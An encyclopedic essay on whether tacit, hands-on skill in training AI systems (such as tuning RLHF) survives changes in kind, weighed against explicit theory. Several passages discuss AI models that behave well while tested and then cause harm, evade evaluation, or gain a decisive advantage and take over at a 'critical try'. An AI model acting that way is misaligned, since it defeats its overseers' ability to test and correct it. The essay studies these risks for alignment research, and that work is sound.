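# Whether hands-on empirical skill transfers when AI systems change in kind

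## What is meant by hands-on skill, theory and a change in kind

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but has not put, and perhaps cannot put, fully into words. The people who train and test AI systems rely on a lot of it. They learn by trial which settings work, what a failing training run looks like and what to try next, and much of this never appears in a published paper. It is an open question whether such skill will still be useful when the systems change in kind and not only in size. A change in kind is a change in how developers build or train the systems, or in how the systems can respond to the people operating them. The question matters most for alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Some researchers hold that skill learned on today's models may fail on much more capable ones, so alignment needs explicit theory, worked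 out from stated assumptions. Others answer that practice adapts faster than theory, and that theories have hidden assumptions too.

### Tacit knowledge and craft

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with cyclists and swimmers. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but cannot say how she does it, and she can stay upright even if her explanation is quite wrong. She attends to the ride as a whole while relying on many small muscular acts, and attending to those acts would spoil her performance. Polanyi treats medical diagnosis as the same kind of skill. A student can learn every symptom in the textbook, but that learning is useless until she has practised at the bedside.

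In explicit inference, by contrast, someone turns to the particulars and spells them out. Polanyi treats the difference as a matter of degree, because someone still has to understand the written statement and see how it bears on experience, and he thinks this understanding is always tacit. So a theorist also uses unwritten know-how whenever she decides that an equation fits a particular case.

Later writers differ on how strictly they define "tacit". The *Tacit Knowledge* page on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, covers only knowledge that cannot properly be passed on through spoken or written instruction. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), uses a looser definition that covers abilities scientists can pass on by personal contact and that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words or diagrams. Graham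 Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definitions, which appear in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, also allow for knowledge that simply has not been written down.

The looser test suits AI laboratories better, since much of what their staff know is unwritten only because the company keeps it secret or nobody thought to mention it. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls this relational tacit knowledge. It is tacit "for no deep reason", and people can make it explicit a bit at a time.

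Collins's sapphire study illustrates how such knowledge spreads. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals could ring for an extraordinarily long time, with a quality factor (a measure of how slowly the ringing dies away) of up to 400 million. Nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million. Then a group from Glasgow visited Moscow, and a Moscow physicist went to Glasgow twice to work with them. In June 1999, after a week together in the laboratory, they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on American-grown sapphire, with no Russian present.

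Sociologists would say that the skill transferred from Moscow to Glasgow, meaning from some people to others. In the question about AI, transfer means using something learned in one setting to do better in a different one. The Stanford measurement is a mild example, with a new laboratory and a new crystal but the same sort of experiment. Knowledge that people cannot write down doesn't necessarily fail under new conditions, though confusing the two senses of transfer makes it easy to conclude that it does. An unwritten sense of when a training run is going wrong might carry over to the next model, even where a setting printed in a paper fails. Craft, the stock of tacit knowledge and working rules that practitioners build up through hands-on trials, contains plenty of both kinds of knowledge.

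### A researcher who tunes RLHF

OpenAI credited reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for much of the success of the first ChatGPT. A researcher who works on RLHF trains a language model in three steps, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. She starts with a model that can only continue a text and trains it on example answers until it responds to instructions. She then has people judge which answers are better, and trains a second model, the reward model, to turn these preferences into a score. Finally, she uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

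The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and training that chases it too hard spoils the model. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, recounts how this happened in a 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues on summarising Reddit posts, where the summaries became repetitive and offensive. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In symbols, the training maximises the average of

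r(x, y) − β · D,

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the starting model (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence), and β sets how much the drift costs. Nothing in the formula gives the value of β. Our researcher has to find it.

She also has to find many things that are not in the formula. Cotra, who argues for early practice on models that already surpass some people at some tasks, lists details that probably affect how well this sort of training works: who the judges are, how well they are trained, how much practice they get, exactly what questions they are asked, and how researchers combine the ratings and check their quality. The summarisation project is some evidence that these details matter. By Cotra's account, its staff used quality control, methods of combining ratings, easier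 framings of the question, and training and feedback for the workers, and so got better results than a naive version of the method would have given.

Little of this is public. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers sometimes calibrate ratings across labellers but don't always document or share how they decide to do it. Three years later, Lambert still ranks collecting preference data among the most opaque parts of the process, and calls the design of the rating interface "more of an art than a science". For example, people can think a model is less intelligent because it answers too fast. He also says a contract with a data supplier usually runs for about six weeks. The buyer uses the first batches largely for calibration and throws much of that data out. An experienced team hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week,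 but a new team may reach the end of the contract still paying for comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust.

### Recipe, diagnostic judgement and learning method

This researcher's skill has at least three layers, and there is no reason to expect them to travel equally well.

A recipe is a specific procedure or setting that worked on a given system. A typical setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training adjusts the model. A recipe can change even between two generations of one model family, and for a routine reason. Lambert reports that the developers of the open model OLMo 2 used a learning rate of 0.00001 for the stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. For its successor, Olmo 3, they used a rate five to eight times as high, in part because new software packed more text into each batch.

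Diagnostic judgement is the trained sense of what has gone wrong and what to try next. Lambert advises scoring many models on a mostly fixed set of tests to learn which scores rarely change. Scores on tests of stored knowledge usually change little at this stage of training, so a drop of 10 or 20 points probably comes from a broken set-up rather than a mediocre recipe. Now that Lambert has published this advice, part of the judgement is no longer tacit. Collins says this happens when a field comes to understand its own procedures. Borderline cases presumably still need someone who has watched many runs.

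A learning method is a practised way of finding new recipes when the old ones fail. Given a new base model, Lambert would try ten learning rates over a wide range, search again within the best region, then repeat the best few settings with different random seeds. Because this routine doesn't rely on last year's learning rate being right, a learning method seems to be the layer most likely to survive a change. But this kind of search works only if the researcher can do many runs, a bad run does no lasting harm, and some score reliably separates good results from bad ones.

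### What theory adds

An explicit theory is a set of stated assumptions from which someone can derive predictions about untried cases and then check them. Craft can be written down without becoming a theory. A table of learning rates, for example, is explicit knowledge in Spinardi and MacKenzie's sense, because one person can pass it to another in symbols, but it does not give the learning rate for the next model.

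A small example comes from the training of reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. In much of this training, a simple program replaces the reward model and gives the final answer to a mathematics problem 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model attempts each problem several times. A common version of the method strengthens or weakens the behaviour in each attempt in proportion to r − m, where r is that attempt's reward and m is the average reward for all attempts at the problem. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, r − m is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from the problem.

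That conclusion holds for any model of any size, as long as the training compares attempts at the same problem. Lambert reports that many teams act on it by keeping only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The derivation supports choosing problems near the middle of that range, because the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p) for a success rate p and is largest when p is one half. The 20 and 80 per cent cutoffs don't follow from the derivation and are part of the recipe.

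Theory of this sort covers only parts of the work. Lambert quotes the developers of Olmo 3, who say that the theory of this later stage of training is less developed, so they have to run multiple experiments to find the best settings for each base model.

### Three kinds of change

The simplest change is to a larger system of the same design, which is not by itself a change in kind. The researcher runs the same three steps, though she may well have to search for her settings again.

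A new design or training method counts as a change in kind, as with the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. With answers that a program could check and longer training runs, many teams dropped the penalty for drift, so they no longer needed a researcher's skill in setting β, the strength of that penalty. The balance of effort also shifted. DeepSeek spent about 147,000 processor-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, compared with 2.8 million on the initial training of its underlying model. By 2026 a single experimental run in this field could take 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. Agents, systems that take many steps with tools to complete a task, brought another change in method. Some developers now train a separate specialist model for each domain and then merge the specialists' skills into one model. Still, Lambert describes the move to reasoning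 models as largely a reallocation of familiar stages, so a change in kind can leave much of the existing method in place.

Alignment researchers worry most about a change in the relation between a system and its operators, because the system may become more capable than the people who evaluate it. Cotra's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. This does little harm in Go, where wins and losses supply the training signal, but health advice has no such signal. If human judges cannot tell which answer is better, their ratings no longer contain what the reward model is supposed to learn, and selecting the judges carefully helps only to a limited extent. AI judges already do part of the rating. When they do, the researcher chooses and instructs a model instead of training people, but she still needs some way to know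 that the judge is right.

A system may also behave differently when it can detect that someone is testing it. Cotra discusses the extreme case, a model that acts helpfully throughout training because it recognizes that it is in training, then does serious harm afterwards. This undermines learning from test results, because a researcher who compares twenty runs and keeps the one with the best scores could be selecting the model that is best at spotting tests. More of the same training on a larger model might be enough to cause this change without a new design, perhaps in one subject and not in another.

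Whether a change is one in kind has to be decided from how the system is built, how it is trained and how it relates to its operators, before looking at how practitioners fared. If a change in kind were defined as whatever breaks old skill, the argument that skill fails under such changes would be true whatever happened. Reasoning models, for example, would count as different in kind only if RLHF specialists had floundered with them. Defenders of practice can cheat in a similar way, by counting "try something and look at the result" as a skill that has transferred, when beginners can do that too.

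### What would count as evidence

A good test compares experienced people with beginners on a changed system. If the experienced people do no better, or do worse because old habits mislead them, that supports the view that skill is local. If they start at a higher level or reach a good result in fewer trials, something has transferred, even if all their old recipes failed. The survival of a technique is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. RLHF is still used now that AI systems act as agents, but this does not show that someone with experience from 2022 tunes it better than a bright newcomer.

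The fair test of a theory is whether it predicts how an untried system will behave. The prediction should be written down before the trial, and preferably practitioners should have expected a different result. If the prediction fails because of an assumption nobody had listed, that counts against the theorists, just as a misleading habit counts against experienced practitioners.

No study seems yet to have tested people's hands-on skill on systems far more capable than themselves across the board. The closest design is "sandwiching", proposed by Cotra, in which researchers pick a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. In one version, expert programmers first train a model to write short functions, and then people who cannot program try to get equally good results from it by a method of their own. The novices stand in for humans dealing with a system that knows more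 than they do. The experts can judge how well the novices did, but nobody could do this if the system surpassed every expert.

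## The argument that skill is tied to the conditions it was learned in

The case against relying on craft has five steps, and different authors supply different ones. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. People build up skill from feedback, and the feedback comes from a limited range of conditions.
2. They cannot list all the conditions their skill relies on, so they may get no warning when one of them lapses.
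3. AI systems much more capable than today's will remove some of those conditions.
4. People relearn a skill through failures they survive, and nobody would survive some failures of a very capable AI system.
5. So explicit theory must carry predictions across the gap.

Steps 1 and 2 are largely conceptual, since they follow from what it means to learn by trial and to know something tacitly, but how narrow the range is and how often people go unwarned are questions of fact. Step 3 is an empirical forecast. Step 4 combines the truism that dead people can't learn with another forecast. Step 5, the conclusion, doesn't quite follow from the other steps.

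Most of this literature is about AI systems, not the people who train them. The worry is that a model that behaves well in the laboratory will behave differently later. Whether a researcher's skill holds up is a separate question, but a related one, because her feedback comes from the model's behaviour. If a later model gives the same responses for different reasons, her trained sense of what those responses mean could mislead her.

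### Feedback from a limited range

The most exact support for step 1 comes from work on neural networks. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until the network makes few errors on the training examples. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that many different sets of numbers achieve this equally well. Some of them solve the problem in quite different ways, so they give different answers on examples unlike those in training. Researchers call this underspecification.

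A simple algebraic example has the same feature. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). The two functions are equal at 0, 1, 2 and 3, where the added term is zero, but at 4, f gives 4 and g gives 28. Repeating the checks at 0 to 3 would never distinguish them, but one check at 4, or one look at the formulas, would.

Nobody can yet work out what a large trained network will do by inspecting it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development to industrial chemistry. Engineers control the ingredients and conditions, and they can predict the model's average error but not exactly what else it will be able to do. Good test scores are therefore not enough to show that a widely used, generally capable system is safe. Researchers would also need to understand how patterns in the training data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour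 in new situations. The paper supports this with a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how such networks learn, which shows that training can favour a simple solution over a more accurate one.

A researcher's own learning is ambiguous in the same way. Twenty good training runs are equally consistent with her having learned something general about training and with her having learned the quirks of one family of models.

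But this shows only that her skill could fail outside its range. Any two situations differ in countless ways, and most of the differences don't matter. The sapphire measurement, for example, still worked after the move to Stanford. A researcher who has worked through several generations of models has also had feedback on the changes between them, so her range extends beyond the latest model. Step 1 alone gives no reason to expect her skill to have a short reach rather than a long one.

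### Going unwarned

Matuschak's story in *Implicit practice* fits step 2. He had spent thousands of hours at the piano and worked with several teachers before he discovered that he was very bad at sight reading (playing a piece one has never seen before). He had the technique and repertoire of a fairly experienced amateur but sight-read like someone perhaps three years into playing. This gap had been holding him back without his noticing, presumably because slowly studying one piece after another had never required him to sight-read.

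The researcher who tunes RLHF may be in a similar position. Her skill relies on the judges being able to tell which answer is better, but she may never have noticed this because it has always been true enough. If it stops being true, the scores can keep rising as usual.

Still, critics of craft often mention this condition. They also point out that developers can throw away a bad run, and that today's models have no real chance to seize power. Once people have named a condition, they can watch for it to lapse. Step 2 therefore has to rest on important conditions that nobody has named yet, and it is hard to say how many there are. Tacit knowledge can also provide a warning, since experienced people often notice that something is off before they can say what. So the step holds only in the weak form that a warning may come but nobody can count on it.

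### What a more capable system takes away

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023) supports step 3 with a story about choosing a dictator. A country considering Bob for the job first makes him mock dictator of a town and watches whether he abuses his power. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the post, and he has no army. Once he can order soldiers to intimidate the parliament, he has options he did not have in the trial.

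Developers might try to simulate the real situation by giving an AI system false evidence that it could take over. Soares allows for such tests, but argues that someone has to judge whether the simulation puts the system in the same internal state as the real situation would, and that this judgement depends on a theory of how the system thinks. Nobody can check that theory against the real situation without bringing the situation about.

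Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) discuss the same story in the *Resources for Chapter 10* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist when their makers change their goals. In the second, they could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers can gather evidence safely only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second.

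The story frightens us because we suspect Bob of wanting power. An AI system that wanted what its makers want would pass from one period to the other without trouble. Soares expects that AI systems won't want this by default, because training produces systems that pursue odd correlates of what the training rewarded. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that like ice cream, and like it only when it is frozen.

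Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, thinks the comparison with evolution is weak because developers can shape training deliberately, whereas evolution was not deliberate. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, and that the process might plausibly break down only far beyond present human abilities. Neither analogy is strong evidence about neural networks, but the breeding analogy makes it harder to treat the evolution analogy as settled.

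Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They point to other researchers' finding that a model's safety training is easy to undo, and take it to suggest that the training changes the model only shallowly and that good behaviour may be more fragile than ability when conditions change. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because deliberately removing a model's safety training is different from making the next model more capable while continuing to train it for safety.

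The story about Bob also has only two stages, while developers release AI systems in many stages. Christiano argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a single big transfer from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. By 2026 many in the field found this view persuasive. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He thinks no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

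Gradual progress makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it, because some system will still be the first with a real chance to take over, however many systems came before it. If an AI system behaves in much the same way whether or not it could get away with misbehaving, the last step resembles the earlier ones, and experience should carry over. If its good behaviour depends on being too weak to misbehave, all the earlier steps could go well and still provide little evidence about the last one.

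The two sides have agreed for a decade that this is an empirical question. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky (2016) accepted that how hard these problems turn out to be for learning systems is a matter of fact, but worried that nobody might be able to test the disagreement before the "mission-critical stage". People who are relaxed about iteration share some of this worry. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But he also describes the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", because the models of that time were not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects a lot to start breaking down once models are far more capable than people.

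### Failures that people can learn from

Even a learning method needs many runs, harmless failures and a reliable score. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, lists the ways these conditions can be lost. He describes ordinary engineering as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Two ways the loop can break are well known among alignment researchers. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first system past the jump has to be right, or a system might behave well to deceive its makers, so that they see nothing to fix.

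Wentworth thinks other breakdowns are more common, and that most of them need neither a jump nor scheming. In his main example, a software executive pays developers for every change that reduces the error messages on her dashboard. The developers soon make the software fail silently, so the dashboard looks better, but customers have the same trouble as before and the hidden faults go unfixed. He argues that RLHF works the same way. Because it rewards answers that look good to a human judge, it removes faults that the judge notices and favours faults that people systematically overlook. This can happen even with a fairly weak model.

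The spoiled Reddit summaries exploited mistakes in the reward model, which the people reading them could see. They don't count against Wentworth, because his concern is with the mistakes people make themselves. More human checking of the same kind would not reveal those mistakes, but a different kind might. A judge with more time, better tools or a known right answer can find faults that ordinary raters missed, so how well a fault is hidden depends on the judge.

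The loop also breaks when nobody knows what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, gets a design that works, and shares it with the world without asking whether it would make a good bomb. Testing how well the generator works would not lead them to ask. Having an AI system suggest the questions may not help either. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and finding out by experiment would be dangerous.

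Christiano's general answer to such worries is that checking a proposal is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. Both of them can be right, because the lord is an extreme case, with centuries of chemistry separating his knowledge from the stranger's. A modern engineer checking a colleague's design shares most of the relevant knowledge. It is unclear whether a human checking an advanced AI system would be more like the lord or the engineer.

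Feedback can also come too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have shown what it did to people over decades. The example doesn't quite fit the argument about iteration, because doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. But it suggests one advantage of explicit knowledge, since people could expect from toxicology a harm that engine tests could not show.

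Wentworth adds that people who know little about a field are bad at choosing experts in it, so they cannot easily improve their choice of advisers by trial and error. He also borrows Christiano's distinction between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A campaigner can learn by trial how to persuade a man to vote for Alice, because the vote shows whether the method worked. The campaigner has no such signal when trying to help the man work out whether he ought to vote for her. Alignment depends on knowing what people want. Trial and error doesn't supply that knowledge, but a theory of how AI systems think wouldn't either, so this difficulty gives little reason to prefer theory to practice.

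Wentworth concludes from his list that people who want to reduce the risk should mostly work on the possible futures in which iteration fails, since humanity probably survives anyway if iteration works for alignment. This is a false dichotomy, because a technique such as RLHF can fix some faults and hide others, and the outcome depends on whether the fixes are enough. Suppose, for illustration, that safety requires finding 95 of 100 dangerous faults, that ordinary commercial testing would find 90, and that extra research on trial-based methods would find another 6. Iteration would then be enough only with the extra research.

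Wentworth has answered this objection by arguing that such middle cases are rare. On this view, companies will fix easily noticed faults anyway because customers complain about them, and it would be an odd coincidence if slightly more of the same effort were exactly enough. That may be right, but it is a guess about how difficult alignment is, and a list of ways in which loops can break doesn't show how often they break completely. Even Harms (2025), who thinks an attempt to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would probably fail, considers in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* whether careful iteration from a partly controlled system might produce one.

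The remaining failures are those nobody survives. A critical try is the first use of a system in conditions where a failure could not be undone. Soares holds that the first use of an AI system able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the planet would be a critical try, which is hard to dispute under that definition. The claim that people cannot learn what they need beforehand is a further one, and Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two. Christiano agrees that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but denies that people can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures.

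Deception is a useful test of the difference because it looks like the hardest thing to study in advance. Researchers study it by building "model organisms", which are real models in artificial settings designed to bring out misaligned behaviour, and seeing which methods detect or remove it. Transformer quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods to breaking point, on the value of a "testing ground for iteration". A method that misses a known kind of deception is certainly not ready. Success is less informative, because the method has passed a test that a researcher wrote, on a system that could not take over.

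Step 4 therefore holds for the last try but is weaker as a claim about the tries before it. People can keep relearning through many failures of growing size, as long as they notice the failures and respond. Whether they will respond depends partly on institutions. Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less.

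### From the failure of craft to the success of theory

If steps 1 to 4 are all true, success with earlier systems doesn't guarantee success at the critical try. Craft could still work there, since the unlisted conditions may happen to hold, but people would lack a good reason to believe that they do. Anyone who wants that reason in advance has to argue about what stays the same and what changes, which is something like explicit theory. Even Christiano, who expects to learn a great deal from experiments, says that on some of the highest-level questions people will have to be "unusually reliant on careful reasoning".

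The argument is a fair case that justified confidence requires theory, but it doesn't show that a good enough theory will exist or be right. If hands-on skill would fail nine times in ten at the critical try, a new theory might fail just as often.

Soares makes this point against his own side with the example of Newtonian mechanics. Newton's theory was simple, and it made astonishingly good predictions in a great many fields. It would still ruin a mission to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. According to relativity, the momentum of a moving body exceeds the Newtonian value by a factor of

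γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. For a satellite in low orbit, moving at nearly 8 kilometres per second, γ differs from 1 by about three parts in ten billion. At half the speed of light the difference is about 15 per cent. A century of successful satellites would not have revealed an error of that size, and nothing in Newton's equations marks the speed at which they stop being accurate. Like the holder of a craft, the Newtonian has no complete list of the conditions she relies on.

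There were some small warnings. Light seemed to travel at the same speed in every direction at all times of year, and Mercury's orbit was slightly off. Soares uses them to show how easily people could overlook such anomalies beside a huge record of success. But astronomers could tell that Mercury was in the wrong place only because a precise theory let them calculate where it should be. A practised feel for the movements of planets would not have picked up so small an error. Even then, astronomers could not explain the error for more than fifty years, until Einstein did so in 1915.

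Soares concludes from the example that people should make the first critical try as undemanding as possible, since theories tend to fail far outside their tested range. Newtonian mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit. Practitioners could follow the same advice by keeping each new system close to the last one.

Failure on the first real try is the last of his three obstacles. The other two arise while people are still developing a theory. One is that understanding how AI systems work would probably help people make them more powerful before it helped align them. Someone who works out what happens inside a model can see where it wastes computation or undermines its own performance, and can fix that long before knowing how to direct its aims. A research programme meant to get people safely across the gap could therefore make them reach it sooner.

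The remaining obstacle is that officials cannot tell real solutions from false ones without a mature science. Soares imagines one team pointing out how rarely its model says bad words, another reporting that its tests show the model can't yet deceive people, and a third planning to have AI systems solve the problem. A regulator has no good way to choose between them. This is a reason to want explicit theory even if craft transfers perfectly, because an official cannot inspect a researcher's feel for a training run. The science Soares has in mind would have to earn its authority through visible results. Its practitioners would hand-write small programs that do some of what trained networks do, in cases where nobody previously knew how to write such a program, and would predict strange failures before anyone found them by trial. Several teams with such records would then have competing accounts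 of how AI systems change as they grow.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are more hopeful about getting such a science. They argue that theory often becomes necessary for safety when people push a technology far beyond its normal conditions, as with steam engines and later nuclear reactors. This is their answer to the view that "empiricism is enough", which is supported by the fact that developers reached the present level of AI with almost no theory of how a network's structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Their proposed programme is itself heavily experimental. It would combine the study of networks' internal structure with mathematics that explains what the structure implies, and with better control over the patterns that training data creates in it.

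They also acknowledge that much is missing. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect the data it learns from, so any theory of how data shapes a network has to cover that case before it applies to agents. They concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. But they also cite work on sparse autoencoders, which pick out interpretable features inside large language models, and recall that the interior of the stars once seemed impossible to study. These are reasons to try, but they have no bearing on whether the work will be finished before it is needed, which is the concern of the argument from the critical try.

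In 2023 Soares wrote that nobody was close to a theory of cognition that predicts even the laboratory data, so worrying about whether such a theory would survive its first real use was something of a luxury. He therefore thinks developers should "stop entirely" rather than switch from craft to theory and carry on, and that humanity should look for another route to a good future, such as uploading, which means running human minds on computers. Turning AI back into a science is his second choice, and he supports it only if people find some way to keep the new science from causing a catastrophe first.

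## The argument that practice adapts faster than theory

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that the field had become alchemy. He was accepting a test-of-time award for an older paper he wrote with Ben Recht, and he used the speech to criticize methods that worked for reasons nobody understood. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he granted that alchemy worked up to a point, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and the Scientific Revolution had to clear away two thousand years of their theories. Rahimi did not want healthcare and elections to rest on that kind of knowledge. His comparison also partly supports the case for practical skill, because people kept the alchemists' glass-making after rejecting their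 theories.

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things first and understood them later: the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thinks this happens because theorists like simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when they matter in practice. He likened complaining that today's practitioners lack a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, whose theory of heat engines came decades after Watt's engine.

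LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous because, by his account, similar thinking had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, although the networks worked well. Training a neural network means moving downhill on an error surface that may have many separate valleys, so nobody could guarantee that training would reach a good one. He compared choosing methods for their proofs to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

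This argument is good about invention but weaker about reliability. LeCun's list contains only technologies that worked, and the order in which people invented and explained them doesn't show how well the inventors' skill held up in new conditions. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* makes the related point that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, may do well to start where the light is and work outwards.

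In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by "rigor" they mostly meant better experiments, of the controlled kind that physicists run. They were not really asking for theorems first, and they did not want anyone to invent more slowly. They objected to "because it worked" as a justification. Their best example concerns gradient descent, the standard way of training a network. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, so the design suits that method. A method that reduces errors on the training examples sooner can therefore give worse results on new examples. Practitioners found this by experiment, and it is a small instance of the worry about local skill.

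Another of the talk's examples turned out to be an ordinary bug. Someone's training had failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers, which looked like evidence that the whole method was fragile. A colleague then found that the software had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero. The talk had other examples of instability, but this one shows how easily people draw a deep lesson from a failure they haven't diagnosed.

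By the end, Rahimi's and LeCun's positions were close. Rahimi said he wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked simple theorems too, but doubted that neural networks would have many of their own, just as the equations for fluid flow or for three orbiting bodies have no general exact solution. More than eight years later, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still describe the training of large models as "more alchemy than science". But they think a theory is emerging that predicts averages and other coarse statistics, much as physicists describe a gas without following every molecule. If they are right, LeCun's doubt about exact solutions matters less than it seemed to, although the theory is arriving after the technology, as he said it would.

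### What the Wright brothers corrected

LeCun's aeroplane deserves a closer look, because the Wright brothers did start with a theory. In 1899 Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for technical pamphlets, and he and Orville learned that there were equations for predicting lift. The lift equation amounted to

L = k · V² · A · C,

where V is the speed of the air in miles per hour, A is the area of the wing in square feet, C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is the Smeaton coefficient, the drag in pounds on one square foot of flat plate at one mile per hour. The brothers took C from the work of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. For k they used 0.005, which John Smeaton had worked out in the 18th century for designing windmills. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, people had accepted this value for almost 150 years.

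The brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-an-hour wind, with the wings at 5 degrees. NASA reports that it could barely lift itself, and only at a much steeper angle. Its lift was about a third of the prediction. From their flights the brothers worked out that k was closer to 0.0033, and the modern drag equation gives 0.00327. Correcting k lowers the predicted lift to about two thirds of the original figure, which is still twice what the glider produced, so something else must also have been wrong.

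To test Lilienthal's figures, the Wright brothers mounted a small wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel so that the forces on them would balance if the figures were right, and rode it through the streets of Dayton. The wing gave much less lift than the figures predicted, but the brothers could not control the conditions well, so they built a wind tunnel. According to NASA, they made between 100 and 200 model wings, tested them quickly, and chose about 30 for careful experiments in which only one feature changed from one model to the next. By the end of December 1901 they had the most detailed data on wings in the world, and their 1902 glider overcame the earlier problems.

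A few months of trials corrected a value of k, the Smeaton coefficient, that had stood for more than a century, which is a strong case for practice. But the Wright brothers knew something was wrong because they had used an equation to predict how much lift to expect. Without it, they would have known the glider was disappointing but had no particular reason to suspect k, although published values already ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, which might have made a sceptical reader suspect it anyway.

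Drag depends on air density, so even the brothers' corrected value of k was right at only one altitude. Their trials could not show this because the early Wright aircraft never climbed high enough for it to matter. The modern equation has a separate term for density, so anyone who reads it can see the problem without a flight test.

### Practising on models that surpass some people

Alignment researchers who favour practice want to test their methods on current models, much as aircraft designers test in wind tunnels. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra observes that engineers in most fields make progress by building prototypes and improving them. She argues that if many researchers try to get the most help they can from models that already know more than some people, they are more likely to meet the serious problems while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe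 and there is time to study them. Otherwise, the world will reach much stronger systems having done only the alignment work that commercial products required.

She also argues against relying on theory. Conceptual researchers mostly look for a single method that would work under nearly the worst assumptions about how models generalise from their training. Such a method may not exist, but there may still be one that works given how models actually learn, which people can find out only by training them. Training may also show that the worst case doesn't arise, which would spare researchers from solving a problem that they couldn't rule out by theory alone.

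Empirical work is also easier to expand, and with more people it can run more trials. Cotra guesses that a strong software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months and start contributing, whereas conceptual research seems to need an unusual sort of taste.

One objection is that practice on health advice or short programs may never reveal treachery, in which a model behaves well only during training. Cotra accepts that her projects don't aim at this problem directly. She replies that hardly any other tractable research does either, that full treachery will probably come after smaller versions of it that researchers can study, and that a significant share of the risk comes from more ordinary failures. The first reply only compares her projects with other research, and the problem is no less dangerous if every approach to it is weak. Her answer depends mostly on the second reply, which is a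 forecast.

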